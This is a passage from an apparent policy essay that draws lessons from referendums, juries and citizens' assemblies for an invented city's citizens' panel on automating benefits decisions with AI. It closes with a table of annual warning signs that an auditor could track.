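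These votes offered no workable alternative, so they would not have been valid consent even if the counts had been honest. The date of the vote mattered as much as the wording. The benefits panel would face a milder version of the same problem if the department laid off caseworkers before the vote.

Rulers can also lose such votes. In October 1988, Chile's military government held a plebiscite, as its own constitution required, on whether General Augusto Pinochet should rule for eight more years. About 56 percent voted no. The opposition had a nightly slot on television and ran its own count, which made a false result hard to announce. Pinochet left the presidency in 1990. Even a checkpoint that a ruler designed for his own benefit can work if opponents can campaign and check the count.

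### Asking again after a no

Ireland has twice voted on a European treaty, rejected it and approved it the following year.

| Treaty | First vote | Turnout | Second vote | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 54% no, June 2001 | 35% | 63% yes, October 2002 | 49% |
| Lisbon | 53% no, June 2008 | 53% | 67% yes, October 2009 | 59% |

Critics say that governments repeat a referendum until they get the answer they want and then stop. No Irish government offered a third vote on either treaty to check whether voters had changed their minds again.

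Repeat votes are easier to defend than this suggests. Between the two Nice votes, European leaders declared that the treaty did not threaten Irish neutrality, and the government changed the constitutional amendment to include a ban on joining a common EU defence. After the first Lisbon vote, Ireland obtained a promise that every country would keep a European commissioner, along with guarantees on tax, neutrality and abortion. In a survey for the government, people who had voted no most often gave a lack of information or understanding as their reason. Voters could also have rejected either treaty again.

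The two reversals seem to have had different causes. On Nice, no votes stayed at about 530,000, while yes votes doubled from about 450,000 to 906,000, probably mainly because supporters who had stayed at home the first time turned out for the second vote. On Lisbon, no votes fell from about 862,000 to 595,000, so many people must have changed their minds or stopped voting. A financial crisis had also begun between the two Lisbon votes, and it may have influenced voters more than the guarantees did.

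Few people object to repeat votes in principle. Ireland, for example, rejected divorce in 1986 and narrowly accepted it in 1995. Repeat votes are more objectionable when a proposer returns quickly with little changed. In the invented city, a panel had an 18 percent chance of approving a proposal that 60 percent of informed residents supported. If the department could bring the same plan to a fresh panel each time, its chance of at least one approval would be 45 percent in three attempts and 63 percent in five.

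Because AI makes it easier for the department to seek repeated votes, the ordinance could bar another vote for a year unless the department meets an objection the panel recorded. The auditor, rather than the department, should decide whether it has.

### Answers that governments ignore

President Emmanuel Macron said he would pass the proposals of the French climate convention "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. The convention's 150 members took this as a firmer promise than most advisory panels get. In June 2020 he rejected three of the 149 proposals, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and said he would take forward the rest. Ministers and parliament then weakened many of them. A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on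 the text.

In February 2021 the members met again and gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had handled their proposals. The government pointed to dozens of measures it had adopted or begun. Much of the disagreement was over whether a weakened measure counted as adopted.

Elected politicians were entitled to change the proposals, since 150 people had no mandate to make law, but it was a mistake to promise that the proposals would not be changed. If it had been clear from the start that parliament would decide, and would have to answer each proposal in public by a set date, the same laws might have passed with less resentment.

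A national referendum can have just as little effect. On 5 July 2015, 61 percent of Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms for a bailout. Eight days later their government agreed to terms that were at least as harsh. The creditors had never agreed to be bound by the vote, so the government could hardly refuse without risking the collapse of the banks. A panel has the same problem if the decision belongs to someone outside the city, such as the vendor of a model the department cannot replace.

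### What the surviving checkpoints had in common

Jurors could not safely refuse to convict until judges lost the power to punish them for it. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict the Quakers William Penn and William Mead over a street meeting. The court locked the jurors up without food, then fined them. Edward Bushell and others would not pay and went to prison. In *Bushell's Case*, Chief Justice John Vaughan ordered Bushell's release and established that a judge may not punish jurors for their verdict.

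The protection still matters. In 1985 a judge effectively told a jury to convict Clive Ponting, a civil servant who had leaked information about the sinking of an Argentine warship. The jury acquitted him anyway. *Forgetting Our Democratic Settlement* (McNulty, 2026) points out that refusals like this can change the law. Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century juries often refused to convict people of minor thefts that carried the death penalty, which put pressure on Parliament to reduce the number of capital crimes.

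Secrecy protects people from punishment that no court would order, such as losing a job or a neighbour's goodwill. Legal entrenchment makes the checkpoint itself harder to bypass. Irish governments put European treaties to a vote partly because the economist Raymond Crotty went to court. In 1987 the Irish Supreme Court ruled that the government could not ratify one of them without amending the constitution, which requires a referendum. French law did not require a referendum on such treaties. French voters rejected a proposed European constitution in 2005, but in 2008 their parliament ratified the Lisbon treaty, which kept much of that constitution's content, without another referendum.

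| Checkpoint | Entrenched in a constitution? | Secret, with deciders safe from punishment? | Organised defenders? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English criminal jury | No | Yes | Many | Survives, with a narrower role |
| English civil jury | No | Yes | Few | Almost gone |
| US criminal trial jury | Yes | Yes | Few in routine cases | Prosecutors avoid it in most cases |
| Swiss constitutional referendum | Yes | Yes | Many | Survives, and voters often say no |

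Secrecy and safety from punishment are present in every row, so they may be necessary but are not enough. Entrenchment stops a legislature from abolishing a checkpoint openly, but it has done little to stop plea bargaining. In these four cases, the clearest difference between the checkpoints that kept their force and those that lost it is whether they had organised defenders. Four cases prove little, and continued use may also be what produces the defenders, since people are more likely to organise around something they still use.

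In Switzerland, organised campaigners limited parliament's ability to bypass popular votes. The constitution requires a popular vote on every amendment, and voters have rejected roughly a quarter of those that parliament proposed. Laws face a vote only if enough citizens sign a petition, and in the 1930s parliament repeatedly avoided such votes by declaring its measures urgent. Campaigners collected signatures for an amendment to limit the practice and won in 1949 with 50.7 percent. The constitution has since required a vote on urgent measures that depart from it, which otherwise lapse after a year.

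This supports the argument in *AI and Democratic Publics*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, that debates about AI and democracy focus too much on deliberation. However well a lottery-chosen panel reasons, it disbands afterwards. Unions, parties, churches, professional bodies and campaign groups are still there when a minister moves the boundary two years later. Barristers, rebellious MPs and campaigners such as those behind The Jury Alliance's *No Juries, No Justice* defended the English criminal jury. The jurors who had served the previous year played no comparable role as a group.

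The organised groups that defend a checkpoint have interests of their own. Barristers earn fees from jury trials, while victims waiting years for a hearing are harder to organise. A checkpoint can survive because influential groups support it, even if it serves the public badly. A city should therefore want groups on both sides to have a stake in its panels, including the claimants who would benefit from faster payments.

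The benefits panel has no natural supporters yet. The caseworkers' union is the most likely to become one, but it would lose most of its members under full automation. The city could fund an association of former panel members and give it the legal right to sue if the department avoids a vote. After ten panels, the association would have up to 600 members, some of whom would know in detail how earlier promises turned out.

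### How AI adds to the pressure

AI first makes delay more expensive. If automation would save a city $10 million a year, waiting three months for a panel costs it $2.5 million. Paying 60 members $150 a day for 12 days costs only $108,000, so cheaper facilitation or note-taking does little to reduce the temptation to skip the panel. Drawing members in advance, so that a panel can start the week a proposal arrives, would save far more.

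AI also increases the number of proposals. If the department wants to change its system every month, a panel for each change would need 720 people a year, and most would probably find the work tedious. Officials would then have a good reason to exempt small changes. As with the English civil jury, the risk is that twelve small exemptions could add up to a system that no panel would have approved. A cumulative limit would help. For example, the city could run the old and new versions on the same files and require a new vote once unapproved changes had together altered the outcome of more than 1 claim in 100.

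The claim that AI decides better than people may be the hardest to resist. When English judges turned against juries in injury cases, they complained that awards varied too much. A well-tested model can be more consistent than any series of juries. The benefits system already makes fewer mistakes overall than the caseworkers. Its vendor may soon offer a second model that predicts how a panel would vote, and point out that real panels often disagree with one another.

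That argument may sometimes be right about questions of fact. If a tool detects forged documents more reliably than panel members can, nobody gains by having them vote on each one. But the argument fails for the decision about how many wrongful refusals to accept, because a better prediction of what people would choose still isn't their choice. In practice, the two kinds of question arrive together, which is dangerous because the department will describe the whole decision as technical. British ministers did this with long fraud trials, where they had a stronger case.

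AI can also weaken secrecy. Even if panel members' written objections are published without names, a model may be able to guess who wrote them by comparing their style with public posts. The auditor could run such a model before publication and offer to paraphrase any objection that the model links to its author.

### Where the historical comparison breaks down

Plea bargaining and the British plan both grew out of a shortage of court time. AI could ease that shortage by transcribing hearings, sorting evidence and finding contradictions in thousands of messages. If trials became much quicker, governments would have less reason to avoid juries. But the same tools would also speed up the alternatives to juries, and a judge or a model working alone would probably save more time with them than twelve jurors who have to deliberate.

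The old checkpoints were also long established. English juries began to settle land disputes in the twelfth century, and their defenders in 2026 could appeal to habits that nearly everyone in the country recognised. A citizens' panel with a veto has no such history, and it could lose its powers in its third year with little coverage in the local paper. The historical record is probably too optimistic a guide to whether a new panel would survive, particularly because it mostly covers institutions that lasted long enough to become famous.

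Defenders have also relied on governments' need for them, since barristers can refuse work, MPs can withhold votes and officials can resign. The gradual disempowerment argument is that AI will make institutions less dependent on people's cooperation. If so, a campaign like the one of 2026 would have less leverage. There was little sign of that in Britain, where fairly ordinary political pressure defeated the central part of a government's plan within a year. The comparison therefore holds best for the next few years, while courts and councils still need large numbers of people.

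In the meantime, AI may help people defend the checkpoint. A department that wants to avoid a vote can use a model to find loopholes in the ordinance that requires one, but a charity can use the model in the same way and ask the council to close the loopholes before anyone uses them.

### Warning signs to track each year

The auditor should publish a short set of counts every year, even if no panel has met. The limits below are suggestions for the invented city, and crossing one is a reason to investigate.

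| What to count | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Major decisions about AI, and how many went to a panel | The share falls for two years running | More of the decisions concern minor matters |
| Claims decided under pilots, voluntary schemes or emergency powers | More than 1 in 10, or any scheme that the city extends twice | A flood or other real emergency |
| Changes to the rules on what needs a vote | Any change made without a public council vote | Correcting an error in the text |
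| Refusals, conditional approvals and proposals withdrawn before a vote | None of these in ten proposals | The department consulted residents early and well |
| Old approvals that a fresh panel would reverse | More than 1 in 5 | Circumstances have changed since the vote |
| Time between a refusal and the next attempt | Under a year, with no recorded objection met | A court ordered a new vote |
| Panel conditions that the department carried out on time | Fewer than 9 in 10 | A panel agreed to the delay |
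| Members who report pressure, or who say they voted against their own view | A rise over two panels | Members trust the survey more and answer frankly |
| Outside groups that commented on a proposal or challenged a decision | None on either side | The proposal affected few people |

Each row needs the total as well as the count. Three refusals mean little without the number of proposals, and the number of panels can stay steady while their share of decisions falls. The auditor should get the list of AI decisions from purchasing records and software logs, because a department that is avoiding panels will probably not report it.

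Someone also has to act on the results. During the debate on the British bill, an MP proposed that the Lord Chancellor should report within 24 months on the time saved and the number of cases still waiting. Under the same proposal, *New Clause 18* (TheyWorkForYou, 2026), the limits on juries could expire in specified circumstances. The city could likewise let every exemption from its panel lapse after a year, as urgent measures can in Switzerland, unless a panel voted to renew it.
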